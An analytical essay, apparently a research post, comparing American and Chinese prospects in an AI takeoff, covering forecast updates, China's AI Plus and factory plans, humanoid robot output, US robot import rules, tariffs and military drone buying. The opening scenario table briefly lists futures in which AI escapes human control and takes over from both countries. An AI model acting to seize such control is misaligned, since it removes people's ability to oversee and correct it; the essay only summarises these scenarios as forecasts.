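| *AI 2027*, race ending | 2027 | US by 2 to 3 months | Doubles in about a year or less | China steals one model, then loses its spies | Neither country, as AI takes over | AI research speeds up before factories can grow, and nobody controls the AI |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, fast | 2033 | US, length not given | Not given | Spies get the code but not the trained model | US at first, then its AI | Superintelligence takes only months |
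| *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, slow | 2033 to 2035 | China by 4 months | Doubles every month after superintelligence | New methods spread within months | China | China has time to catch up in chips and deploy more robots |
| Anthropic, strict controls | By 2028 | US by 12 to 24 months | Not given | Mostly blocked | US and its allies | American policy works |
| Anthropic, weak controls | By 2028 | US by a few months | Not given | Distillation and chip evasion continue | Undecided, with China gaining | China adopts AI faster |
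| *AI Global Scenario-Planning* | None described | Varies | Not given | Not a main variable | US in two futures, China in two | Compute and adoption |

Only *AI 2027* and the slow branch of Dean's story give doubling times for automated industry, and these differ by a factor of about 12. Dean's doubling time of one month also applies only after China has won the AI race. None of these scenarios describes a country that leads in factories, stays behind in AI and still wins a long contest, so they are poor evidence against that possibility.

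### What events have changed

*AI 2027* was close on compute and the software lead. Epoch AI's estimates of the American and Chinese shares of compute nearly match those in the scenario, and leading Chinese models lagged by close to the scenario's six months in tests in the summer of 2026. But China has not visibly concentrated its chips as it does in the scenario, where one protected site holds 40 percent of them by February 2027. Nor has anyone publicly confirmed a theft like that of the model Agent-2 in the scenario.

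American policy has moved towards Anthropic's strict version. In late November 2026, according to reports collected in AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), Nvidia, which had already stopped selling AI chips to China, stopped sending them to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the United States tightened its rules. Even so, Bloomberg reported the same week that at least two Chinese data centres had Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which the United States had not approved for export to China.

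Of OpenAI's four scenarios, "China's AI+ World" fits some of the evidence best. The United States is still adding most of the world's new compute, while cheap Chinese models are spreading even among American companies. But American companies still dominate paid AI services, so China is gaining users faster than revenue.

The expected date of takeoff has moved back and forth. When Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their median forecasts were later. Lifland's median for AI that could do all of a leading company's coding was 2030. In July 2025 the group changed its model, which made the median a year and a half later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) then found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. Later data raised that estimate to about 75 percent.

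After that, the forecasts predicted faster progress. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because the length of the coding tasks AI could complete seemed to be doubling every four months rather than every five and a half. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) shortened the forecasts slightly again.

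The largest change came in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's finding that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and its guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculated that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put it five months ahead of the original scenario. All the forecasters now expect AI in 2027 that a company would prefer to a team of the world's best human researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

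A change this large should make readers cautious about the new date as well as the old ones. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4 percent chance of such a large speedup by November. The group's biggest source of evidence was METR's report, whose findings are uncertain. However, simpler methods also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. One extends the trend in the share of Anthropic's research done by AI, and gives late 2027.

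Dean's story has China mastering advanced lithography by 2031 and building 200 million robots by 2032. If the new forecast, which Dean helped make, is right, AI takeoff will come before either date. If it came in 2027, China would have about 10 percent of the world's AI compute and little more than 2 million factory robots. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training the AI behind the takeoff, and perhaps the model itself, but it would still have far fewer chips to run it on.

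An early start does not guarantee a fast takeoff. If AI automated research in 2027 but took until the mid-2030s to reach superintelligence, China would have time for much of the build-up in Dean's slow branch. *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's preferred scenario, would also give China time. In it, governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and make all AI research public so that dozens of companies around the world can catch up. Copying is part of this plan, so no country could rely on a lead in software.

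## What is China betting on?

The Chinese government supports chips and advanced models, but its published plans focus most on getting AI into factories, shops, hospitals and public offices. This bet makes most sense if AI improves over many years, because China would then have time to put it to work throughout its economy, as it does in the scenarios where it wins. The bet could fail if the United States reached superintelligence while Chinese companies were still installing older models.

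### The plans

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published guidelines for expanding its "AI Plus" initiative. The guidelines, *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), cover science, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. They target a "penetration rate" for smart devices and AI agents of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. In November 2026, planning officials promised to deepen the initiative through 2030, according to China Daily's *Use of AI to expand across industries* (2026).

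The targets may be easier to meet than they sound. Smart devices include not only robots but also phones, computers, cars and home appliances with AI features. The document also does not define what the percentages are a share of. If officials counted everyone who owned an AI phone, China could pass 90 percent without changing how its factories work.

A separate plan for factories is more specific. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) and seven other government bodies published it in January 2026. MIIT's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026) sets these goals for 2027:

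- three to five general-purpose AI models in deep use in manufacturing
- 1,000 industrial AI agents
- 100 high-quality industrial datasets
- 500 typical uses of AI for other companies to copy
- 1,000 companies that serve as examples

The plan also encourages local governments to give companies vouchers for computing power and models, and calls for pilot production lines for humanoid robots. Officials can meet most of the plan's numerical targets by funding projects and choosing companies. None of the targets measures whether factories produce more or at lower cost.

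The 15th Five-Year Plan, published in March 2026, sets China's priorities until 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute notes in DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) that the plan mentions AI 52 times, up from six in the previous one. The plan also treats embodied AI, which acts through robots and other machines, as an industry of the future alongside quantum technology and nuclear fusion. But none of its 20 main indicators concerns AI models or computing power. The closest is core digital industries' share of GDP, which the government expects to rise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030.

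Readers disagree about how much the plan stakes on AI. Caixin's *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI* (2026) calls the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued", while Paul Triolo of the Asia Society describes AI as the organising logic of a broad industrial transformation. Both descriptions fit, because the plan mentions AI almost everywhere but mostly as a tool for other industries. The German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push* finds that the plan prioritises broad use of AI over an exclusive focus on frontier research.

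### Why put adoption first?

The economic reasoning is that a weaker model can raise total output more than the best one if enough factories use it. Suppose the best AI raises a factory's output by 20 percent, but only 10 percent of factories use it. Total output rises by 2 percent. If a weaker model raises output by 15 percent and 40 percent of factories use it, total output rises by 6 percent. This argument holds only where the weaker model is good enough to do the job. It is less convincing for AI research or cyberattacks, where a small difference in ability can decide whether a model succeeds.

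The State Council lists abundant data, a complete industrial system and many places to use AI as China's advantages. Factories are customers for AI companies, and the government wants large state-owned companies to try new products first. Factories also provide data, which could start the loop in which more robots lead to better robots. Large training centres in Beijing, Shanghai and Hefei coordinate robot data for start-ups, according to *Embodied AI*, a 2026 report by MERICS, a German think tank that studies China.

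China's electric-car industry makes robot hardware cheaper. Robots can use the same batteries, cameras and laser sensors as cars, and several carmakers now also build robots. XPeng's humanoid robot, for example, navigates using algorithms the company developed for self-driving.

Chinese regulators can also open markets quickly. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, reported in March 2026 that robotaxis were running in more than 20 Chinese cities, while six American cities allowed commercial services. American companies had started testing years earlier. Zhang attributes the difference to a political system that can change laws, grant permits and set up local trials at the same time once it considers an industry strategic.

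The government mostly steers companies with money. Its finance ministry has proposed giving domestic products a 20 percent price advantage when public bodies compare bids. Charles Sun of Yale writes in the DigiChina collection that subsidies have reportedly halved electricity costs for some data centres that use Chinese AI chips. A national venture fund and three regional funds will invest 1 trillion yuan (about €120 billion) over 20 years in robotics and other new technologies, an average of only about €6 billion a year for all of them.

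China still depends on foreign technology even as it concentrates on applications. Most major Chinese robot companies use Nvidia's products, including small computers inside their robots. MERICS notes that American export controls have not yet focused on such chips but could as the chips become more powerful. One German and two Japanese companies also supply 90 percent of the special ball screws that robots need for precise movement.

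### Do China's leaders expect superintelligence?

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, argued in November 2025 that Chinese leaders mostly do not believe AI could improve itself to superintelligence. In his account, China expects to need about ten years to catch up in chips. Until then, it will accept models one or two years behind, as long as it leads in using AI in robots, drones and factories. Alexander reasons that leaders who believed in such self-improvement would find this gap alarming. He bases his account mostly on personal conversations, and he considers Liang Wenfeng, the head of DeepSeek, an exception.

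The Five-Year Plan offers some support for this view, since it mentions general AI only in passing. It lists a "brain-inspired general intelligence system" among brain-research projects, and elsewhere promises to explore ways to develop general AI. The blog post *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan* concludes that the plan's drafters probably do not understand what general AI would mean, because that promise takes up less than half a sentence in 140 pages.

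Johanna Costigan, who co-edited the DigiChina collection, sees caution instead. The government mentioned general AI in its five-year plan but not in its 2026 work report, which suggests a long-term goal. The Chinese term also emphasises a wide range of uses more than humanlike intelligence. Costigan's interpretation is more convincing, since a government can take a technology seriously without planning its economy around it. And if China had a secret project to build superintelligence, it would be unlikely to announce it in a public plan.

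#### Signs of a larger ambition

Other analysts think China is seriously pursuing general AI. An opinion piece in the South China Morning Post acknowledges that AI Plus stops short of this goal, but argues that the policy's emphasis on basic capabilities is a sign of wider ambitions. According to MERICS, Chinese policymakers see general AI as one possible benefit of embodied AI, so their spending on robots may be aimed at general AI as well as manufacturing.

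CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for one Chinese lab to match the American ones, not as much as the United States has overall. In 2023 the Communist Party set up a Central Science and Technology Commission under Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang. Ding also leads the group that directs research money to critical chip technologies, so one senior official oversees both strategy and funding. Harithas expects China to build clusters of 100,000 chips or more, and suggests that it could hide them at aluminium smelters or other sites that already use a lot of electricity.

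Much of this is inference, because Harithas deliberately takes the viewpoint of a Chinese planner and works out what would make sense, which doesn't show what China has done. The suggestion about hidden clusters is also hard to test, because failing to find any would be consistent with it.

China's main programme for coordinating compute is weak evidence of a race to superintelligence. The National Unified Computing Power Network, launched in 2022, should eventually work like an electricity grid, sending computing jobs to data centres with spare capacity. This would help a factory or hospital that needs a few chips. It would be less useful for training a frontier model, because tens of thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly, which is much easier when they are in one place. The network's target for 2025 was also modest. It was 300 exaflops (a measure of computing speed), about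 a thirtieth of what Harithas estimated five American AI companies would have by the end of 2024, although the two figures may not measure speed in the same way.

The government's interest in very large clusters is better evidence. AI Plus calls for faster progress in the technology for building them, and the Five-Year Plan calls for studies of whether to build them. But studying whether to build such clusters is a much smaller commitment than giving one lab most of the country's chips.

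The labs seem more ambitious than official policy. Liang has said publicly that the goal is to create general AI, and the best Chinese models are only about four to nine months behind, a smaller gap than Alexander thought the government would accept. But Alexander points out that DeepSeek is much poorer than the American technology giants, so a build-out on the American scale would need the government's support. The labs' beliefs may therefore matter less than their ability to persuade officials.

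#### Making the best of a chip shortage

China's emphasis on applications could also be a response to export controls. A government that cannot get enough chips to lead in training has good reason to concentrate on using the models it has, whatever it believes about superintelligence. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China thinks the controls are pushing the government to get more out of its existing hardware. The Five-Year Plan calls for sharing compute nationally, limiting wasteful local data centres and moving companies to large cloud providers. Sun explains the release of free models in a similar way, saying that when compute is scarce, a company can give its model away and compete on efficiency.

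But the emphasis on applications is older than the chip controls. In a January 2022 text cited by MERICS, President Xi Jinping called for digital technology to serve the "real economy". The United States introduced its broad controls on AI chips that October. Export controls therefore probably explain the focus on efficiency and domestic chips better than they explain the focus on industry.

#### What would settle the question?

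All three explanations could be partly true. A leader can doubt superintelligence and also be short of chips, while the head of a lab still hopes to build superintelligence. But the explanations predict different decisions.

| What to watch | Leaders doubt superintelligence | Leaders are seeking it | Leaders are adapting to a chip shortage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets scarce chips | Many companies and cities | One or two labs, even if industry has to wait | Whoever can get the most out of them |
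| What happens if chips become plentiful | Most of the extra chips run models for industry | The state builds huge training clusters, probably in secret | Labs train much larger models, and policy shifts towards the frontier |
| What happens to the best models | Companies keep releasing them | The state keeps them secret | Companies sell access to more of them once they can serve customers themselves |

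A large increase in China's chip supply would be the best test of whether its leaders are seeking superintelligence. While chips are scarce, a government that doubts superintelligence may behave much like one that wants it but is waiting for more chips. An order that took chips from profitable companies and gave them to one lab would be strong evidence that leaders were seeking superintelligence.

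So far, China has not visibly concentrated its chips in one project. The labs that now keep more of their best models private could be doing so for ordinary commercial reasons. The evidence fits a government that does not expect superintelligence soon but lets its labs try to build general AI. Its approach could change quickly if American AI advanced suddenly.

### What has AI done for Chinese factories?

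By the middle of 2026, more than 30 percent of China's larger manufacturers had adopted AI, according to ministry figures in Xinhua's *China deepens AI integration in manufacturing amid industry boom* (2026). The country had also built more than 56,000 basic smart factories, over 9,000 advanced ones and more than 500 at the next level up. These figures show that AI is spreading, but they don't measure how much difference it makes. A company might count as an adopter whether it has one AI camera checking for scratches or uses AI to run a whole plant.

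Only 49 factories had reached the highest of the four levels by November, including 34 new ones, according to Yicai Global's *China Expands List of Flagship Smart Factories in Industrial AI Drive* (2026). That is fewer than one for every 1,000 basic smart factories. The 34 new factories reported that their labour productivity had risen 34.4 percent on average, according to *China unveils 34 new flagship enterprises to accelerate AI-driven transformation* (2026) in the state-run Global Times.

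An increase of that size across Chinese industry would be enormous, but these factories are a poor guide to the rest. The government chose them as models, and nobody compared them with similar factories that did not use AI. New machines, better management or higher sales may have caused part of the increase.

Individual examples have similar problems. JAKA Robotics told Xinhua that its robot had cut its time per bin at a car-headlight factory from 105 seconds to 28. The company said it had also cut the setup time for a new job from 12 months to 57 days. If other companies can do the same, robots could spread much faster. But the 105 seconds seems to be the robot's earlier time, so the comparison doesn't show whether the robot is faster than a person.

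### What do the humanoid robots do?

China's production of humanoid robots has grown very quickly. The country made 12,800 in 2025 according to MERICS, or shipped 14,400 according to Xinhua. In the first half of 2026 it shipped more than 40,000, or 97 percent of the world total, according to an industry leader cited in Liao's *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (2026). Zhang Jiaqi's *China expects humanoid robot production to exceed 100,000 units this year* (2026) reports that a ministry official expects production of more than 100,000 for the whole year. If output then doubled every year, it would reach 1.6 million in 2030, close to the low end of Epoch AI's estimate of what the world could make that year if robots became able to do most manual work.

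The robots' abilities have not grown as fast as their numbers. In 2025 most went to training centres, research labs, warehouses and factories. UBTech, a leading maker, was testing its robots in electric-car plants, where they sorted materials, inspected parts and did simple assembly. Chinese humanoids still had trouble connecting cables and inserting small parts. In August 2026, industry executives said the robots struggled with tasks that required intuition or departing from programmed routines, according to *China's humanoid robots aren't smart enough to take your job* (2026).

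Price is another obstacle. The average Chinese humanoid costs 300,000 to 500,000 yuan. The Chinese broker Guotai Securities calculates that a robot is worth buying only if it costs 160,000 yuan or less. That is the cost of employing a worker for two years at 80,000 yuan a year, so the calculation assumes that the robot does as much as the worker.

UBTech's founder says humanoids in Chinese factories are half as efficient as people. At that rate, a 300,000-yuan robot working one shift a day would save 40,000 yuan a year and take seven and a half years to pay for itself. Working three shifts would shorten that to two and a half years, not counting electricity, repairs and charging time. Greater reliability could therefore help as much as a lower price, because a robot that often breaks down cannot work three shifts a day.

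### Waste and resistance

China may be making humanoids faster than customers can find uses for them. *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1* (Li, 2026) reported in September that mass production had outpaced proven demand. About 150 Chinese companies make humanoids, and many are losing money in a price war. A representative of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, has publicly warned that the crowded market could lead to overcapacity and leave less money for research. Sales of robots for research or training do not show that factories will want them too.

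Some investment in computing has also gone to waste. Schaefer says local governments rushed to build data centres to meet official targets, often without checking whether they had enough electricity or customers. State-owned companies and public agencies also tend to run their own small data centres, which use scarce AI chips less efficiently than large cloud providers do. China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. Schaefer thinks the state can fix this problem more easily than its shortage of advanced chips.

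Job losses may be a harder problem for China's government than data centres. Alexander expects the government to be able to override worries about them. MERICS is less sure, because several studies conclude that AI will destroy Chinese jobs much faster than it creates them. Youth unemployment is already around 17 percent, and many of China's nearly 300 million migrant workers have insecure jobs and no safety net. A shrinking workforce gives the government a reason to automate, but the jobs robots take will not always be those of retiring workers. If robots became good enough to replace people in large numbers, the government might have to choose between using them as fast as possible and keeping workers employed.

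## How has the United States responded to its manufacturing weakness?

Since 2024, American AI policy has widened from chip factories to power supply, and then to robots, drones and machine tools. So far the government has done more to restrict imports and change how the military buys weapons than to get new machines into American factories, and several of the largest measures are still plans.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
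|---|---|
| Subsidies for chip factories (2022) | TSMC already makes chips in Arizona |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Recommends support for robotics, with no production targets |
| Investigation into imported robots and machinery (opened September 2025) | Found a security threat; talks with trading partners, no tariffs yet |
| Metals tariffs that also cover machinery | In force, with lower rates for some machines until the end of 2027 |
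| Ban on foreign-made humanoid robots | Announced July 2026 |
| Tariffs over foreign overcapacity | Proposed November 2026 |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Due to begin operating by October 2027 |

### From chips to robots

The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to subsidise chip factories and gave companies a 25 percent tax credit for building them. The government awarded TSMC up to $6.6 billion for its site in Arizona. The Trump administration continued to support domestic chipmaking but changed the terms. Congress raised the tax credit to 35 percent in July 2025, and in August the government took a stake of about 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel, paid for mostly with grants that Intel had not yet received.

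President Joe Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum on AI treated industry mainly as a supplier of compute and hardly addressed the industrial capacity needed to use AI. It directed officials to speed up permits for data centres and for the power plants, transmission lines and fibre links that serve them. It also ordered a study of America's competitive position in AI. The suggested topics were chips, capital, skilled workers, computing power and electricity, and did not include robots or ordinary factories.

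*America's AI Action Plan*, which the Trump administration published in July 2025, went further by calling it crucial that the United States and its allies become world-class manufacturers of drones, self-driving cars and robots. The plan changed the government's view of the problem more than its spending. It recommends paying for new manufacturing technology through existing research and defence programmes, and recommends that the Commerce Department work out with companies what is holding back American robot and drone production. This part of the plan is short and has no production targets, while the parts on data centres and the electricity grid are much more detailed.

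### Why does the United States make so few robots?

SCSP's *The Robot Deficit* rates the United States and China in five categories. It gives the United States a narrow lead in innovation but finds it significantly behind in industrial capacity, market ecosystem, talent pipeline and national leverage. It concludes that China has a decisive lead in robotics for advanced manufacturing, and that this lead will probably grow unless the United States makes a concerted effort. SCSP considers automation essential to rebuilding American industry because wages are high and factories are short of workers.

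The four deficits are probably related. A country with few robot makers will also have fewer engineers trained in making robots and fewer parts suppliers, so one weakness can lower several ratings. The assessment also reflects robot production more than robot use, since American factories still have more robots per worker than Chinese ones.

The rating for talent seems to conflict with CSIS's *Why The United States Needs Robots to Rebuild*, which describes the United States as the world leader in robotics talent, research and software. Both could be right if the country has the best researchers but trains too few engineers and technicians. CSIS blames the failure of universities, companies and local supplier networks to work together. CSIS's *Tech Edge* adds that the United States has lost its advantage in machine tools, but that China has not broken into the high end of the market. Europe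 and Japan lead there, so part of the American weakness is relative to allies.

American factories have also been slow to adopt new technology. In *Manufacturing's Missing Revolution*, Gary Wang, a strategist who has worked on industrial software, gives the example of predicting when a machine will break down. A factory needs sensors, a wireless network, networking equipment, security, cloud computing and someone to make it all work together, often from six or seven companies. It also needs records of past breakdowns, which may exist only on paper. None of the parts is very useful alone, and sales typically take one to two years because factories want to try the technology on a few machines first. In 2024 only 2 percent of American manufacturing used 5G.

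Wang argues that China dealt with this problem through a 2017 State Council plan, which called for common ways to identify machines, about ten large software platforms and 300,000 industrial apps. The plan shows what China intended, but not how well it worked. Wang credits China with "legions" of fully automated factories, but only 49 had reached the top official level of smart manufacturing by November 2026. Wang's explanation of slow American adoption is more convincing than the praise for China, and it suggests that cheaper or better robots alone would not be enough.

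### The investigation into robot imports

On 2 September 2025, the Commerce Department opened an investigation into imports of robots, industrial machinery and their parts under Section 232 of a 1962 trade law, which lets the president restrict imports that threaten national security. The department asked companies how many such machines the country needed and how many American firms could make, according to White & Case's *Trump administration initiates Section 232 investigation on robotics and industrial machinery*.

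The law gives the department 270 days to report, so its report was due at the end of May 2026. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told executives that the department was still studying subsidised Chinese robots and might act afterwards, according to AsiaOne's *US Commerce Secretary signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026). According to Trump's proclamation of 28 October, the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026), the department delivered the report within the previous 90 days, so it was at least two months late.

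The investigation found that these imports threaten national security. According to *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* (Stan, 2026), the proclamation says that the country needs the machines to build aircraft, ships and munitions, and that American companies do not make enough of them. It also warns of security flaws in parts from "certain foreign entities," which it does not name. But Trump imposed no tariffs. Lutnick and the US Trade Representative must negotiate with trading partners and report back within 180 days, by late April 2027. If the talks fail, Trump could still impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production.

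After an investigation found that imported robots threaten national security, the Trump administration chose talks over tariffs. It was the third such choice in about three months, following wind turbines and commercial aircraft, according to 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026) ("US finds imported robots threaten security, Trump seeks talks and holds off on tariffs"). Boston Dynamics, an American robot maker, saw the proclamation as a strong sign that the government would support a domestic supply chain. Bob Little, a former head of robotics strategy at the parts maker Novanta, was more worried about sensors, actuators and precision gears, which few American companies make. FANUC, Yaskawa and Teradyne Robotics have announced investments to expand production in the United States, but robots assembled there can still depend on foreign gears.

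Another problem is that a tariff on all imported robots would mostly affect those from Japan and Europe, which supply most robot hardware in the United States, even though Lutnick's complaint was about China.

### The ban on foreign humanoids

The government acted faster on humanoid robots. In July 2026 it banned those made abroad (AFP, *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad*, 2026). Nearly all humanoids come from China, so the ban shut out most of the current supply.

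There is a reasonable security case for this, because a humanoid carries cameras and microphones around a workplace, and whoever controls its software might be able to switch it off in a crisis. The immediate harm is also small, because today's humanoids do little useful factory work. The harm would be much greater if robots became able to do most manual work within a few years, because American factories would have to wait for American robot plants, which Epoch AI expects to take two years or more to build from scratch. In the meantime, American robot makers will have less competition at home, but they will still have to find affordable alternatives to Chinese parts.

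### Do tariffs help factories or hurt them?

American companies already pay tariffs on some machinery because of the metal in it. According to Taft's *Trump Amends Tariffs on Steel, Aluminum, and Copper Imports*, in April 2026 Trump set duties of 50 percent on certain steel, aluminium and copper products and 25 percent on some goods made from them. He set a temporary lower rate for certain fixed industrial machinery and power equipment. Thompson Hine's *President Trump Modifies Section 232 Tariffs on Aluminum, Copper and Steel Imports* (2026) notes that as the tariffs spread to more products, they affected American industries that use industrial and farm equipment.

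The government then lowered some of the rates. From 8 June 2026 until the end of 2027, forklifts, bulldozers and other mobile equipment generally face a 25 percent tariff, or 15 percent if they come from a country with a suitable trade deal (Weaver, *Trump Administration Modifies Section 232 Tariffs*). *Annexed Opportunity* (Tabor, O'Casey and colleagues, 2026) lists construction and mining equipment among the products that benefit most. The administration had therefore accepted, at least in part, that tariffs on machinery make it harder to build things.

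Suppose an imported machine costs $1 million and saves a factory $250,000 a year. It pays for itself in four years without a tariff and in five with a 25 percent tariff. Some factories would still buy it, but others would keep their old machine or build abroad. The factories that buy these machines are also a much larger part of the economy than the industry a tariff would protect. In 2024 American companies made about $86 billion of robots and industrial machinery, while factories using such equipment shipped about $7.1 trillion of goods, according to figures in 商傳媒.

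Supporters of tariffs reply that American machine makers will never reach a competitive scale if subsidised imports take their customers. Learning curves offer some support for this argument. In Davidson and Hadshar's figures, the cost of hardware halves after one to 2.5 doublings of production. Even at the slow end of that range, a company whose machines cost 25 percent more than imports would match the imports' cost before its production had doubled once. But this assumes that foreign costs stay the same. Chinese companies make far more robots, and their costs are also falling as they produce more, so an American company would have to grow faster than they do.

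The case for tariffs also depends on how soon an industrial explosion is expected. A country that expected one in 20 years could afford to pay more for machines while its own suppliers learned. A country that expected one in three years would probably do better to buy as many foreign machines as it could, because those machines would help to make the next ones. Even then, tariffs might make sense for a few products that a rival could cut off in a war.

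### Data centres compete with factories

Factories and data centres need many of the same things, including transformers, electricians and grid connections. In the short run, a data-centre company can usually pay more for them, because a delay leaves billions of dollars' worth of chips idle.

Data centres are already pushing up electricity prices. PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern and midwestern states, holds auctions to secure enough power plants for peak demand. The price rose from about $29 per megawatt-day for 2024–25 to $329 for 2026–27. For a factory with a peak demand of 10 megawatts that pays the auction price, the yearly charge rose from about $106,000 to $1.2 million. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63 percent of the cost of the 2025–26 auction to data centres. Much of American heavy industry is in states that PJM serves, such as Ohio and Pennsylvania.

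Construction workers are also scarce. Associated Builders and Contractors, a trade group, estimated that the American construction industry would need to attract 349,000 more workers in 2026 to meet demand. Immigration policy has made it harder to staff at least one project. In September 2025, immigration officers detained about 475 people, most of them South Korean, at a battery plant that Hyundai and LG were building in Georgia. Hyundai's chief executive expected this to delay the plant by at least two to three months.

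The conflict between data centres and factories may ease with time. Data centres guarantee demand for new power stations and grid equipment, which factories could use later. If AI can soon run robots and design better machines, putting data centres first might be the quickest way to expand industry. But if a factory has to wait for an electrical transformer because a data centre gets it in 2026, the factory benefits only if AI becomes useful enough to it to make up for the delay.

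Wang criticises the American debate for concentrating on chip subsidies and export controls while giving little attention to what it takes to build and run a data centre. The AI Action Plan has since covered power and the training of electricians, but it does not specify which should get priority when a data centre and a factory need the same grid connection.

### Allies as suppliers and targets

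The United States cannot replace all the machines and materials it imports, so it has also tried to secure them from friendly countries, partly through Pax Silica, the American-led group for AI supply chains. In January 2026 Trump decided against an immediate tariff on processed critical minerals and ordered 180 days of talks with trading partners (Thompson Hine, *No Section 232 Tariff Now on Processed Critical Minerals*, 2026).

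Sunny Cheung and Nathanael Cheng, writing in The Wire China in February 2026, argued that the United States still had no national robotics strategy. They called for a coordinating body in the White House, government purchases to increase the use of robots, and joint investment in parts with Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Europe. They particularly recommended Taiwan as a source of drone parts made without Chinese suppliers. Both work for a Taiwanese research institute, but their advice on joint investment fits the trade figures, since Japan and Germany make many of the precision parts that the United States lacks. Members of the House of Representatives have proposed a national commission on robotics, but it would mainly make recommendations.

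However, American trade policy also puts pressure on allies. In November 2026 the government proposed tariffs on major trading partners, including the European Union and China, over their alleged excess manufacturing capacity, according to AFP's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026). Yet spare capacity in Germany could be useful to the United States in a contest with China. The threat of tariffs may persuade some European companies to build factories in America, but it could also make European governments less willing to give up sales to China when the United States asks them to.

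The Pentagon has used a different method for rare-earth magnets, which both drones and robots need. In July 2025 it agreed to buy a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which owns the main American rare-earth mine. It also guaranteed the company a minimum price for ten years and promised buyers for all the magnets from a planned new factory. Unlike a tariff, this does not raise the price other manufacturers pay for imported magnets, but taxpayers bear the cost if Chinese competitors cut their prices.

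### Buying drones in bulk

The military can create demand for American factories more directly than any other part of the government. Its first large attempt to do so, the Replicator programme, began in August 2023 and aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous weapons within two years. According to press reports, it had delivered only hundreds by the deadline.

In July 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to treat small drones more like ammunition than aircraft, which lets junior commanders buy and use them with less paperwork. The Drone Dominance programme followed, with a budget of about $1 billion. Under its original plan, the Pentagon would first order 30,000 attack drones at about $5,000 each and, by the last phase, 150,000 at about $2,300 each from fewer companies. The first order equals little more than one day of Ukrainian production. Still, raising orders while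 lowering prices is a sensible way to build an industry, because companies can invest in larger factories if they know a bigger order is coming.

In a 2026 memo, Hegseth centralised control of drones and defences against them under a single manager, who reports directly to the Pentagon's leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). Scanlon (2026), in *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*, describes the change as part of his push to field weapons faster. On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which will work on autonomous and robotic weapons for all the services (Trevithick, 2026, *Vision For New Autonomous Warfare Command Laid Out By Pentagon*). Each service will also set up its own command under it (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare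 Command*).

*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the timetable in a memo of 30 November. The officials who wrote it had until 4 December to send instructions to the services, including on new careers in robotics, and have until the end of the year to discuss the command's powers with Congress. They plan to propose a commander to Trump by 7 January 2027 and to begin operations by 1 October. A new command of this kind needs a law. If Congress does not pass one, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has, according to the memo.

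The command's mission includes working with industry to build drones quickly and "winning the cost exchange," which means making an enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. A single buyer with common requirements could help manufacturers by letting them make long runs of one design instead of small batches for each service. But the command cannot make motors or batteries itself, and if American drones cannot use Chinese parts, the number of suppliers may limit production more than the number of orders.

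Hegseth's team is called Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which an outnumbered English army used longbows to defeat the French. Vincent points out that France won the war. The comparison suits a short conflict, which new weapons can decide, better than a long one, in which the larger side has time to rebuild and copy the weapons.

### Has industry grown?

The clearest measured effect is on factory construction. Spending on new factories roughly tripled between early 2021 and mid-2024, to about $240 billion a year, according to the US Census Bureau. Chip and electronics plants accounted for much of the increase. Spending then fell during 2025. The boom began before the measures on robots and machinery, so it is evidence for subsidies, not tariffs.

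American factories installed 12 percent more robots in 2025 than in 2024. At that growth rate, annual installations would take almost 20 years to reach the number Chinese factories installed in 2025. Policy may not have caused even this increase, because the investigation opened only in September. Some companies could also have bought robots early to avoid a possible tariff, which would reduce later sales.

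Productivity is a more worrying sign. Wang cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that found output per worker in American manufacturing was flat from 2007 to 2022. New machines normally raise productivity, so either factories bought too few or they got little out of them. Wang also cites a United Nations forecast that the American share of world manufacturing will fall to 11 percent by 2030 while China's rises to 45 percent. That would be a sharp break from recent trends. China's share was still about 28 percent in 2024, and the American share had fallen by less than five percentage points in the previous 19 years.
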